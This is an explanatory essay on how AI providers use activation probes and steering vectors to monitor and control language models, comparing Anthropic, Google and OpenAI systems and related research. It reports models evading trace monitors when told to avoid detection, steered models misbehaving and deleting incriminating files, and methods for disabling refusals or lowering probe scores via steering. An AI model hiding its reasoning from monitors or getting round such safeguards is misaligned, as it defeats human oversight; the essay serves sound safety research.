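Averaging two classifiers' logits helps more when they miss different things. The probe and the Haiku-based classifier together missed fewer harmful exchanges than either did alone. They also beat the two text classifiers combined, which cost about a third more to run. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for averaging on the same data they tested on, which makes any such combination look slightly better than it is. But equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku-based classifier,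 so this can't account for much of the gain.

### Anthropic's production system

The system that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has two stages. The probe scores every exchange during generation. If its score passes a threshold, a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange too, and the system combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

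For example, a probe logit of 2 and a classifier logit of −3 give a final logit of −0.25, so the text classifier can outweigh a moderately high probe score. This lets Anthropic set the first threshold low, since most exchanges that exceed it will still get an ordinary answer.

In December 2025, Anthropic tested the system in a shadow deployment, where it scored live conversations without affecting what users saw. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. The full system flagged 0.05%, or 500 in a million, which would have ended in a refusal. The table compares this system with the three that came before it.

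| System | Compute overhead (first system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-teaming attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a text classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

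The clearest gain is in reduced computation. In the third system, the small text classifier processed all the traffic and accounted for about 77% of the computation, while the larger one processed about 10% of the traffic. Replacing the small classifier with a probe that needs almost no computation reduces the overhead from 27.8 to about 6.4. Sending 5.5% of the traffic to the larger classifier instead of 10% then reduces it to 3.5. Anthropic had earlier reported that its first published version added about 23% to the cost of running the model. If that figure applies to the first row of the table, the new system adds less than 1%.

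The improvement in refusals is large only against the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for the first published version, which is the figure Cunningham and colleagues compare with their 0.05%. Their own implementation of that design refused only 0.073%, and both of the systems in between refused less than the new one. These figures also include correct refusals, so they aren't strictly error rates.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the new system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer scoring at least half as well as one from a model with no safeguards. Nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions.

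One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is the lowest rate in the table, but a single event is weak evidence for ranking the systems. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four vulnerabilities on average. If attempts were independent, chance alone would give one or none about 12% of the time. At the third system's rate, one or none would occur almost half the time. The conditions also changed between campaigns. In the last two, Anthropic replaced half of the questions and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, which should have made their work easier. However, experts outside the paid programme found methods that worked on all eight questions against the third system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The results support the claim that the probe-based system is about as robust as its predecessors at a small fraction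 of the cost, but they don't show that it is more robust.

Anthropic has since used probes against a wider range of misuse. Fortune (2026) reported that the company deployed them with Claude Opus 4.6 to detect cyber misuse in real time, and that it expected some friction for legitimate security researchers. The security company NeuralTrust describes the same two stages for the later Claude Opus 5, with a probe on all traffic followed by a trained language model. The system lets users look for vulnerabilities in source code but blocks the same work on compiled programs, where the purpose is more often to attack someone else's software. Anthropic also gave the safety classifiers on Claude Fable 5 a larger margin than those on its other models, so they block more borderline requests.

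### Google's probes and the problem of long prompts

Google DeepMind published its own account, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), in the same month as Anthropic. The two designs were not entirely independent, since Google DeepMind took one of the probes it tested from earlier work at Anthropic. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of that month's papers, remarked on how similar the designs were but described them as independent.

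Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read one layer from the middle of the model and judged the prompt without the reply. Cybersecurity is hard for any classifier because an attacker's request can look much like a defender's, and both resemble ordinary programming.

Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. Training on long prompts too takes an enormous amount of memory. At gpt-oss-120b's width and two bytes a number, a single layer's activations for one million-token prompt would fill 5.8 gigabytes. Kramár and colleagues loaded all their training activations into memory at once, which was impossible with long prompts. Swapping the data in and out made training 22 times as expensive, so they looked for a probe that could learn from short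 prompts and work on long ones.

The difficulty lies in how a probe combines the scores of many tokens into one. The simplest probe takes their mean:

f = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ

where xⱼ is the activation at token j and n is the length of the prompt. Suppose 50 harmful tokens score 10 each in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, and all the others score −1. The mean is −0.9994, practically the same as for a prompt with nothing harmful in it. This probe missed 99% of the long attacks.

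An attention probe learns which tokens deserve more weight. It first passes each activation through a small neural network, which gives yⱼ, and then computes

f = Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)

Here v scores each token and q determines its weight. The full version adds up several such "heads", each with its own q and v. This helps with short prompts, but in a long one the ordinary tokens can still outweigh the harmful ones. Even if each of the 50 harmful tokens got 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, together they would have only about 5% of the total weight. The attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks.

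Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe takes the highest score in the prompt for each head h and ignores the rest:

f = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

Adding harmless text to a prompt can't lower its maximum token score, but each extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in ten million scored high by accident, a 900,000-token prompt would have about a 9% chance of containing one. MultiMax missed 0.4% of the long attacks but flagged 7.8% of harmless long prompts.

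The design they selected is a compromise between the last two. It computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages. Like Anthropic's smoothing, this requires several suspicious tokens close together. They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and improves a program, to search for new designs. It tested about 2,500 and produced one similar to MultiMax without being given the idea.

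| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of token scores | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 6.18% |
| Highest running average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.4% | 5.35% |
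| Highest windowed attention average (selected) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 0.1% | 1.72% | 9.74% | 4.76% | 2.53% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the text | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.01% | 13.42% | 2.21% |

The best probes trained on short prompts came close to the one trained on long prompts, and to the two larger language models at less than a ten-thousandth of those models' cost. Kramár and colleagues write that one variant of the windowed probe outperformed all the language models, but in their own results its weighted error is 2.50%, higher than Flash's or Pro's.

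The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and Google wants to avoid flagging ordinary users. A classifier can therefore have a low weighted error and still miss many attacks. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, and Flash missed 14%. The probe also flagged 7% of short, harmless questions about security and 11% of harmless conversations on the subject. A customer whose business is security would therefore have a false alarm rate far above the 0.7% in the table.

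As in Anthropic's tests, the probe and the language model had different weaknesses. The selected probe missed 2.4% of prompts that used publicly known tricks for getting past safeguards, while Flash missed 8.7%. The probe did worse than Flash on prompts that another model had rewritten to escape detection, missing 42% compared with Flash's 21%.

Kramár and colleagues combined the two differently from Anthropic, using two thresholds and no averaging. A low probe score clears the prompt, a high one flags it, and Flash decides the cases in between. Consulting Flash for about 8% of prompts gave a lower error than either classifier alone, and they report that such a combination can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. But the error bars are wide and overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

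These results come from test sets. Google has deployed probes that detect cyber misuse in the public version of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed that work. They also say their methods do little against an attacker who keeps adapting to the defense.

### OpenAI's activation classifiers

OpenAI introduced probes, which it calls "activation classifiers", with GPT-5.6 in July 2026. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), they run on the two more capable models, Sol and Terra, but not on Luna, the cheapest.

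When the classifiers detect activations that suggest the model is about to produce harmful content, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. If the check confirms that the content is harmful, the system blocks the rest of the reply. Otherwise, it resumes sending text. A false alarm from the classifiers therefore briefly delays the reply instead of blocking it. OpenAI applies this arrangement only to higher-risk uses.

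On Sol and Terra, activation classifiers also help decide whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If they or an older type of classifier find that it does, the conversation goes to what OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, a language model trained to apply the company's rules. The reasoner determines which category of risk a reply falls into, if any, and blocks replies in the most serious categories. As in the Anthropic and Google systems, a classifier that uses little compute checks everything, and one that uses more checks only what the first stage flags.

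OpenAI trains and tunes the classifiers separately for each model because the patterns of activation differ. In a linear probe, each number in W applies to a particular position in the activations, and that position generally represents different things in models that were trained differently. If the models also differ in width, W has the wrong length for the new model. A text classifier can move from one model to the next unchanged, but a provider that relies on probes has to train new ones for every model it releases. It can reuse much of the labeled data, and the training takes little compute.

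OpenAI tested the monitoring system on a deliberately difficult set of examples and reported its recall, the share of harmful cases that it flagged.

| Area | Flagged from the prompt | Flagged from the reply | Flagged overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

These figures cover the whole system, including the safety reasoner, so they can't show how well the activation classifiers perform on their own. They also leave out false alarms, and high recall is easy to achieve if false alarms aren't counted. OpenAI does say that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and that some legitimate users will run into them.

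Outside testing of OpenAI's cyber safeguards was less encouraging than Anthropic's testing of its own system. In every round, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found ways past the safeguards that worked across many different requests, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones it was told about, and the institute expected to find more. Unlike ordinary attackers, the institute's testers could read the safety reasoner's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and could see the classifiers' verdicts as they worked. Anthropic's paid red-teamers worked on different questions in a different field, so the results can't be used to rank the two companies' systems.

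OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same sequence of pause, check and decision for this next-generation model, again with classifiers trained for it alone. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have the same safeguards as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, so Sol has activation classifiers and Luna does not. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it concentrated its new work on training the model to refuse and on tracking suspicious activity across conversations.

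GPT-6 Astra also has a new monitor for actions the model itself takes that the user didn't ask for, such as deleting files or sending private data elsewhere. As OpenAI describes it, this monitor works from text, reading the model's reasoning trace and its actions. The same system card reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its trace and less likely to put incriminating information there. In tests that instructed Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit a model beyond reading its trace.

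## What does steering do, and why is it harder to offer through an API?

Steering uses write access to a model's activations to change its reply, whereas a probe only produces a score. The operator finds a direction in the activations that corresponds to some property, such as refusing a request, and shifts the activations along or against it.

### Making a steering vector

The usual method starts with two sets of prompts that differ mainly in the property of interest. Let D₊ be prompts that the model refuses and D₋ prompts that it answers. The operator runs both sets, records the activation h at one layer for the last token of each prompt, and subtracts one average from the other:

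v = mean of h over D₊ − mean of h over D₋

Anything the two sets have in common, such as their language or typical length, contributes to both averages and roughly cancels. During a later request, the server adds the vector to the residual stream, usually at every token:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model away from the property.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, h₁ and h₂. Two refused prompts give (3, 1) and (1, 3), which average (2, 2). Two answered prompts give (0, 3) and (2, 1), which average (1, 2). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the steering vector, v = (1, 0). Now a user words a harmful request so cleverly that the model is about to comply, and the activation is h = (0, 2). For simplicity, assume that the server adds the vector after the last layer and that only three tokens can come next. The logits are 2h₂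 − h₁ for "Sure", h₁ + h₂ for "Sorry", and 3h₁ − 3h₂ for "forbidden", which makes no sense at the start of a reply.

| α | h′ | "Sure" | "Sorry" | "forbidden" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | (−2, 2) | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 0 | (0, 2) | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| 2 | (2, 2) | 11.7% | 86.7% | 1.6% |
| 4 | (4, 2) | 0.1% | 49.9% | 49.9% |
| 6 | (6, 2) | 0.0% | 1.8% | 98.2% |

At α = 2 the model usually refuses, and at α = 6 it produces nonsense. Each logit changes in proportion to α, so when α is large enough, the model outputs the token that best fits v regardless of context.

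In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 SAE features related to social bias and politics, at strengths from −20 to 20. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed fairly steady between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range.

Steering had side effects even within the safe range. Turning a feature labeled "gender bias awareness" up from −5 to 5 raised measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views moved answers about immigration more than a feature for immigration did. Anthropic concluded that a feature's label doesn't reliably predict the effect of turning it up. Goyal and Daumé therefore propose testing whether steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities, leaves closely related behavior unchanged, and still works on unfamiliar inputs. For example, a vector meant to stop a model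 from refusing harmless requests shouldn't also stop it from refusing harmful ones.

### Suppressing awareness of a test

A model may behave better when it recognizes a test than it does in real use. Anthropic examined this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 100 prompts that gave the model a chance to do something unethical, such as destroying evidence. Without steering, the model wrote that it suspected a test in more than 80% of its responses and never misbehaved.

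Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes steering the model against 14 directions related to tests or fiction. Ten were SAE features, including one labeled "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one stating that the assistant was being tested and one stating that it was talking with a user. Every vector made the model mention tests less often. Misbehavior rose to 8–9% with the most effective vectors, while most of the others produced 1–5% or none. Steering with ten random SAE features at the same strength produced no misbehavior, so the increase doesn't seem to come from general damage caused by strong steering.

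Eight or nine misaligned responses in 100 are very unlikely to be chance, though one could be. The effect varied by test. Misbehavior rose by only a few percentage points on prompts about sabotaging research and stayed at zero on prompts about financial crime. The vectors may also have affected more than the model's awareness of being tested. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should, and Anthropic acknowledges that steering may simply have impaired its reasoning.

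Anthropic repeated the exercise on later models. With Claude Opus 4.6, the main effect was a modest rise in cooperation with misuse. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, gives two possible explanations. The model may be more willing to assist misuse in real conditions than tests suggest. Or it may recognize misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, in which case steering would remove a defense that also works in ordinary use. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a similar pattern for an early version of that model. The output became strange once the steering vectors were longer than about a tenth of the length of a typical activation.

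Steered tests may become less reliable if models learn to detect the steering. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open-weight models to report when someone had added a vector to their activations. The best model detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts absent from its training, up from 7.9% before fine-tuning, and raised no false alarms. It missed vectors whose directions differed greatly from those in its training. Learning to detect steering also didn't help the models resist it. When steered toward wrong answers, all five models tested gave those answers more often after fine-tuning than before.

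### Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

Steering can also change a model's character. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions extracted from descriptions of traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. An operator with read access can measure how far a model's activations lie along such a vector, for example to check whether fine-tuning has altered the model's character. Write access lets the operator strengthen or weaken the trait, or steer during training to prevent an unwanted change.

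In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extended the method from single traits to whole characters. They had three open-weight models play 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost, and recorded the average activation for each. They then subtracted the average across roles from the average for the model's normal behavior to get the "Assistant Axis", which measures how much the model is acting as the helpful assistant its developer trained it to be.

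In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when helping with code or writing. They drifted away in philosophical discussions about AI and in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users. In one of these, Llama 3.3 70B encouraged a user who was expressing suicidal thoughts. Drift only moderately predicts harm, though. For example, the angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

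To limit drift, Lu and colleagues used a conditional form of steering called activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

In this formula, v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 2, the formula adds 3v to bring the position up to 5. If the position is 6, the activation doesn't change. Ordinary steering would shift the activation by the same amount in both cases.

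Capping reduced harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The jailbreaks succeeded at least 65% of the time without capping, so more than a quarter would still have worked with it. Capping worked best when applied to 8 of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Lu and colleagues chose the best settings using the same kinds of tests, which probably makes the result look somewhat better than it is. They tested no frontier or reasoning models and describe using the method in production as an open problem.

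A provider could report a conversation's position on the axis to a customer without write access. The customer could then end the conversation or pass it to a person, but couldn't apply the cap.

### States that no prompt produces

A customer without write access might hope to find a prompt that has the same effect as steering. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that, almost certainly, no prompt produces exactly the same activations. Their argument compares the steered activation for a prompt s with the ordinary activation for any other prompt s′:

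g(Θ) = ‖h(s′; Θ) − h̃(s; Θ)‖²

Θ stands for the model's weights and h̃ for the steered activation. The two activations match only if g is zero. With the usual smooth components, g is a real-analytic function of the weights, which means that a power series describes it exactly around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that randomly drawn weights have zero probability of landing in. The proof rules out the first case by constructing one set of weights for which g isn't zero. An earlier result extends the conclusion from random weights to trained ones. Because there are only countably many prompts, the probability that any of them produces a match is also zero. Even a vector chosen to force a match at one token almost certainly fails to match at the next.

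Mishra and colleagues also searched three small models for prompts that matched given activations. The search recovered the original prompt token by token from ordinary activations, but failed at the first token when the activations were steered. They then tried prompts containing up to 64 examples of the model answering harmful questions. With 32 or more examples, the model often answered new harmful questions, but its activations were farther from the steered ones than they had been with no examples.

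The theorem concerns exact equality, which limits its practical meaning. It would apply equally to a vector a million times shorter, which would be too short to change the reply. It also treats activations as real numbers, but computers round them. The search still gave the same result on a model with heavily rounded weights. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a prompt can get to a steered state.

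Different activations can still lead to similar text. Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 4% of a set of harmful requests. Removing its refusal direction by steering raised this to 99%, and forcing its reply to begin with "Here" raised it to 93%. But a version trained to withstand disturbances to its activations complied with 91% of the requests when steered and none when its reply was forced to begin with "Here". The measure is crude because it only looks for standard refusal phrases, but the gap between 91% and 0% is very large.

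A customer who can't steer a model can often get a similar result by prompting, but can judge it only by the output. In a preliminary test on questions about abortion and immigration, Anthropic found that prompts shifted the answers about as precisely as feature steering did. Prompting is less useful when the user is working against it, because the user's text can override the customer's instructions, whereas activation capping applies whatever the user writes. It is also hard to use a prompt to suppress a model's awareness of being tested, because telling the model that it isn't being tested brings up the subject.

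Steering results are weak evidence about ordinary use for the same reason. The 8–9% figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that representations of testing affect the model's behavior, but it isn't an estimate of how often the deployed model misbehaves. A jailbreak that requires steering poses no direct threat to a closed model whose users can send only text, unless the provider starts selling write access.

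### Why write access is riskier to sell

In the worked example, α = 2 makes the model refuse a request it would otherwise have granted, and α = −2 makes it even more likely to comply. An API that accepts any α would therefore let customers weaken refusals as well as strengthen them. Mishra and colleagues removed the refusal direction from seven small open-weight models, and each then complied with at least 91% of harmful requests.

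Steering can also disable the provider's own monitoring. A linear probe on the steered layer computes

z′ = Wᵀ(h + αv) + b = z + αWᵀv

so a vector for which Wᵀv is negative lowers the score. Take the probe from the previous section, with W = (1.5, 1, −2) and b = −4, which gave the activation (4, 1, 0) a score of 0.95. Adding v = (−1, −1, 1) with α = 1 reduces the logit from 3 to −1.5 and the score to 0.18. A customer wouldn't need to know W, since a vector chosen for some other purpose could have this effect by accident. A probe on an earlier layer would be unaffected, but Anthropic's most accurate probe used every layer. With read access alone, a customer might learn how to word a request so that it gets past a probe, but couldn't change the activations that the probe scores.

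Offering only features that look harmless reduces these risks but doesn't remove them, because a feature's label doesn't reliably predict its effects. A provider would need to test each feature at each strength, and then in combination with others, and even 29 features make 406 pairs. The provider ran its safety tests on the unsteered model, so each customer's steered version would be untested.

### Steering interfaces that companies have offered

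Anthropic has invited outside developers to apply for a Beta Steering API (The Decoder, *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek*). According to the sign-up form, developers would be able to control a subset of Claude's features. They had to agree not to use the API in products or to bypass Claude's ethical training, and Anthropic could monitor their use and withdraw access at any time. There seems to be no public account of how the trial ended.

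The company Goodfire went further with Ember, a hosted service it launched on December 23, 2024. Ember ran two open-weight models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. According to Goodfire's *Quickstart*, customers could search for features, edit them, see which were active in their own data and save the altered model. A function called Auto Steer chose which features to edit, and how strongly, based on a short description. Goodfire also demonstrated conditional steering, which increased refusal when the system detected a jailbreak. Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* argued that steering gives finer control than prompting. A business with ten kinds of customer, for example, could adjust a few features for each instead of maintaining ten prompts.

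To prevent misuse, Goodfire removed features linked to dangerous or explicit content, filtered inputs and outputs, and considered safety researchers' requests for access to the removed features. These limits mattered less than they would have for a closed model, because anyone could download the same Llama models and steer them without restrictions. *Mind the Coherence Gap*, an outside evaluation, compared Auto Steer with prompting and found that Auto Steer had serious trouble keeping text coherent.

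A notice on Goodfire's site, dated February 2026, lists the SAE interface and API as deprecated but gives no reason. The cause may have been weak demand, poor results or a change in the company's plans, so Ember's end doesn't show that selling write access is too dangerous. Businesses can still use free software to steer open-weight models they run themselves.

Providers can also steer a closed model without telling the customer. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard against helping others build highly capable AI. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the safeguard could make the model less effective on such requests through altered prompts, steering vectors or light fine-tuning, without notifying the user. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours, after strong objections. Requests that trigger the safeguard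 now go to Claude Opus 4.8, and the user can see when this happens.

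## How much do internal signals add to what a customer can already observe?

Internal signals add most when the model has information that its text doesn't show, such as that the answer it just gave is probably wrong. They add less when the task is to detect something in the text itself, such as a threat, because a good text classifier can usually do that too. Results are mixed for deliberate deception by the model, where internal signals should help most, and few studies have compared a probe with a strong text-only method.

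A probe helps a customer only when it catches something their other tools miss, so its accuracy alone doesn't measure what they lose without it. Suppose 100 conversations are harmful and the customer's text classifier catches 80 of them. A probe that catches 90, including all of those 80, adds only 10, while one that catches 60 adds 15 if 15 of them are among the 20 the classifier missed. A fair test therefore compares the probe with a baseline, the score that someone without internal access could reach on the same cases.

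Apart from small rounding effects, the text and the weights together determine a model's activations:

h = f(text, weights)

A model's activations are computed from the text and the weights, so whatever they add to the text comes from the weights. They can show what this particular model knows and how it is treating the request. The text here includes the reasoning trace, which many customers can't see, so a probe may also pick up something from there. A capable enough text classifier should be able to match a probe at detecting a threat in a reply, because the threat is in the text. But another model that reads the same text may have no way to tell whether the first model knows that its answer is wrong.

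### Asking the model or probing it

*Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) compared three ways of using a version of GPT-4o as a monitor. Tillman and Mossing work at OpenAI, so they had access to the model's activations.

The first way was prompting. They gave the model a passage, asked whether it contained harassment, for instance, and compared the logits for the two possible answers:

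s = z(Yes) − z(No)

The first method was to ask the model a question about the passage. This needs no training examples, and a customer can do something close to it by reading the model's answer. The second method was an ordinary linear probe on the activations at the end of the passage, about three-quarters of the way through the layers. The third, prompted probing, combined the two. The model read the passage and the question, and the probe scored its activations just before it answered.

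The tests covered harassment and violence in passages labeled by experts, wrong answers to factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4o, and the sentiment of film reviews. Tillman and Mossing measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

Prompting did well for a method that used no labeled data, but probes did better once they had enough examples. On wrong factual answers, every kind of probe did substantially better than asking the model. Prompted probing needed the fewest examples and transferred well from English to other languages.

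Tillman and Mossing trained a second classifier on two inputs, the prompted probe's logit and the score s from the model's answer. It did about as well as the better input alone, so the model's answer added almost nothing to a good probe. Anthropic did gain from combining a probe with a text classifier, but its classifier was a separate model, whereas Tillman and Mossing took both scores from one model reading one prompt.

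The prompting baseline was weaker than what a customer could achieve today. Tillman and Mossing put little effort into wording the questions, and the model had to answer without reasoning first. They also didn't train a text classifier, which is what most companies with labeled data would do. They informally observed that a much smaller moderation model trained on a larger dataset matched or slightly beat their best methods on harassment and violence. A customer with that classifier would have gained no accuracy from a probe on those two tasks.

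The result on wrong factual answers is harder to match from outside because it depends on what GPT-4o knew. But a customer who sees only text can ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Tillman and Mossing sampled five answers to each question and kept the questions on which all five were right or all five were wrong. Five wrong answers can still differ from one another, and the researchers didn't test whether this disagreement would have revealed the errors as well as the probe did.

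### How much of the signal is output confidence

A model that is about to make a mistake often spreads its probability over many tokens. A probe that predicts errors may be detecting only this lack of confidence, which anyone with access to logprobs can see. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) measures how much of a probe's signal remains after removing the part explained by confidence.

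Carmichael, an independent researcher, ran open-weight models on Wikipedia text and recorded the loss for each token:

ℓ = −log p(actual next token)

The loss is high when the model gives the real next token a low probability. Carmichael also recorded the model's confidence (the probability of its top choice) and the norm, or length, of the activation vector. Carmichael then used a linear probe on one layer to try to predict whether the loss was higher than expected from confidence and norm.

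The control works by removing from both the probe's score and the loss whatever each shares with confidence, and then correlating what is left. With confidence c as the only control, the partial correlation between the probe score p and the loss is

r(p, ℓ | c) = [r(p, ℓ) − r(p, c) · r(ℓ, c)] / √[(1 − r(p, c)²)(1 − r(ℓ, c)²)]

Suppose the probe score has a correlation of 0.5 with the loss and −0.6 with confidence, and the loss has a correlation of −0.7 with confidence. The partial correlation between the probe score and the loss, controlling for confidence, is (0.5 − 0.42) / 0.57 = 0.14. Controlling for confidence therefore removes almost three-quarters of the original correlation.

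Carmichael applied the same idea to ranks instead of raw values and controlled for both confidence and norm. For the smallest GPT-2 model, the correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289, and confidence accounted for nearly all of the drop. Across 14 models, the controls removed an average of 60.3% of the raw signal, ranging from 44% to 76%.

A stricter control used a small network to predict the loss from the model's final layer. This prediction approximated everything the output could reveal about the loss, including through the shape of the whole probability distribution. With this control, GPT-2's correlation at its best layer fell from 0.288 to 0.140. The correlation did not fall to zero, so the earlier layer held information that this network could not recover from the final layer.

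The 60.3% is redundant only for someone who can see the model's probabilities. A customer of GPT-6 Astra gets no logprobs, so even a probe that detected only confidence would give that customer new information. The provider could supply this information without a probe, however, by returning the probability of the top token.

The internal signal that remains after the controls has little proven practical value. Carmichael applied the probes trained on Wikipedia text to three sets of questions, covering reading comprehension, medicine and common misconceptions. The probe flagged the 20% of cases it scored as most suspicious, and a second monitor flagged the 20% with the lowest confidence. In seven of nine combinations of model and question set, between 10.9% and 13.4% of all errors were caught only by the probe.

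Random flagging would do almost as well. If the confidence monitor catches a share c of the errors, a monitor that flags 20% of cases at random will catch

0.2 × (1 − c)

of all errors by itself. With c at 40%, that comes to 12%. For GPT-2 on ordinary text, Carmichael calculated that 13.0% of all errors would be caught only by random flagging, compared with 14.9% caught only by the probe. There is no such calculation for the three question sets, so the probe may have been no better than chance there. On fluent false statements it was close to chance for all three models, with AUROCs of 0.499, 0.568 and 0.556.

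This is consistent with Tillman and Mossing's success with wrong answers. They trained their probes on labeled right and wrong answers, while Carmichael trained only on how well the model predicted Wikipedia. A general-purpose error signal seems much harder to get than one trained for a particular job.

The remaining signal also varied between models of similar size. After the first set of controls, the correlation was 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 3B and 0.091 for Llama 3.2 3B. Carmichael treats anything up to 0.15 as too weak to use. Pythia is a family of research models trained in nearly the same way at different sizes. Three of them, each with 24 layers and 16 attention heads, scored about 0.10, and six others scored between 0.21 and 0.38. One of the three had a usable signal early in training but lost it as its predictions kept improving. Carmichael tested nothing larger than 32 billion parameters,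 but if this holds for larger models, a provider's probes could become less useful when it releases a better model.

### Probes on an agent's tool calls

A help assistant that can move money needs closer watching than one that only answers questions. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026), who work at the bank Barclays, built probes to do this monitoring, using two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 27B.

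Researchers took a public dataset of agents working through multi-step tasks and averaged the model's activations over the last 32 tokens before each step. They converted these averages to sparse autoencoder (SAE) features and trained two linear probes on them. The tool-need probe predicted whether the next step required a tool, such as a search or a calculation. The tool-risk probe predicted whether the next tool call would be low, medium or high risk. They also trained probes directly on the activations.

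The table adds the simplest possible baseline, which is to give the most common answer every time.

| Method | Tool need, gpt-oss-20b | Tool need, Gemma 3 27B | Tool risk, gpt-oss-20b | Tool risk, Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer every time | 51.5% | 50.9% | 88.8% | 86.7% |
| Probe on SAE features | 75.3% | 71.4% | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Probe on raw activations | 81.8% | 81.0% | 94.0% | 96.3% |

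Accuracy is a poor measure of the risk probes on SAE features, because most tool calls in the data were low risk. Answering "low" every time would have scored less than two percentage points below the probes while missing every dangerous call. On gpt-oss-20b, the SAE probe caught 49 of 69 high-risk calls, and the raw probe, on a slightly different set of cases, caught 64 of 83.

A text-based check would have done even better. Tatsat and Shater assigned the risk labels by looking for keywords in the tool's name, counting tools that send email or run code as high risk and searches as low risk. When a customer supplies its own tools, the model only writes a request to use one, and the customer's software can read the tool's name before carrying out the request. A simple list of names would score 100% on these labels. The probe gives its warning slightly earlier, before the model has written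 the request, but this helps a bank little because it can refuse the request anyway.

A harder and more useful test would be to detect whether a permitted tool is about to do something harmful, such as sending an ordinary payment to the wrong account, but the labels don't cover this.

Predicting whether a tool is needed is a more interesting case, because always guessing the most common answer would be right only about half the time. Tatsat and Shater didn't report how a text classifier would have scored on the same conversations, but it could plausibly have come close to the probe. In one conversation, the probe gave a 0.88 probability that a tool was needed when the user asked for Tesla's income statement, and 0.20 at the next step. A reader can often tell from the transcript whether the data has already arrived.

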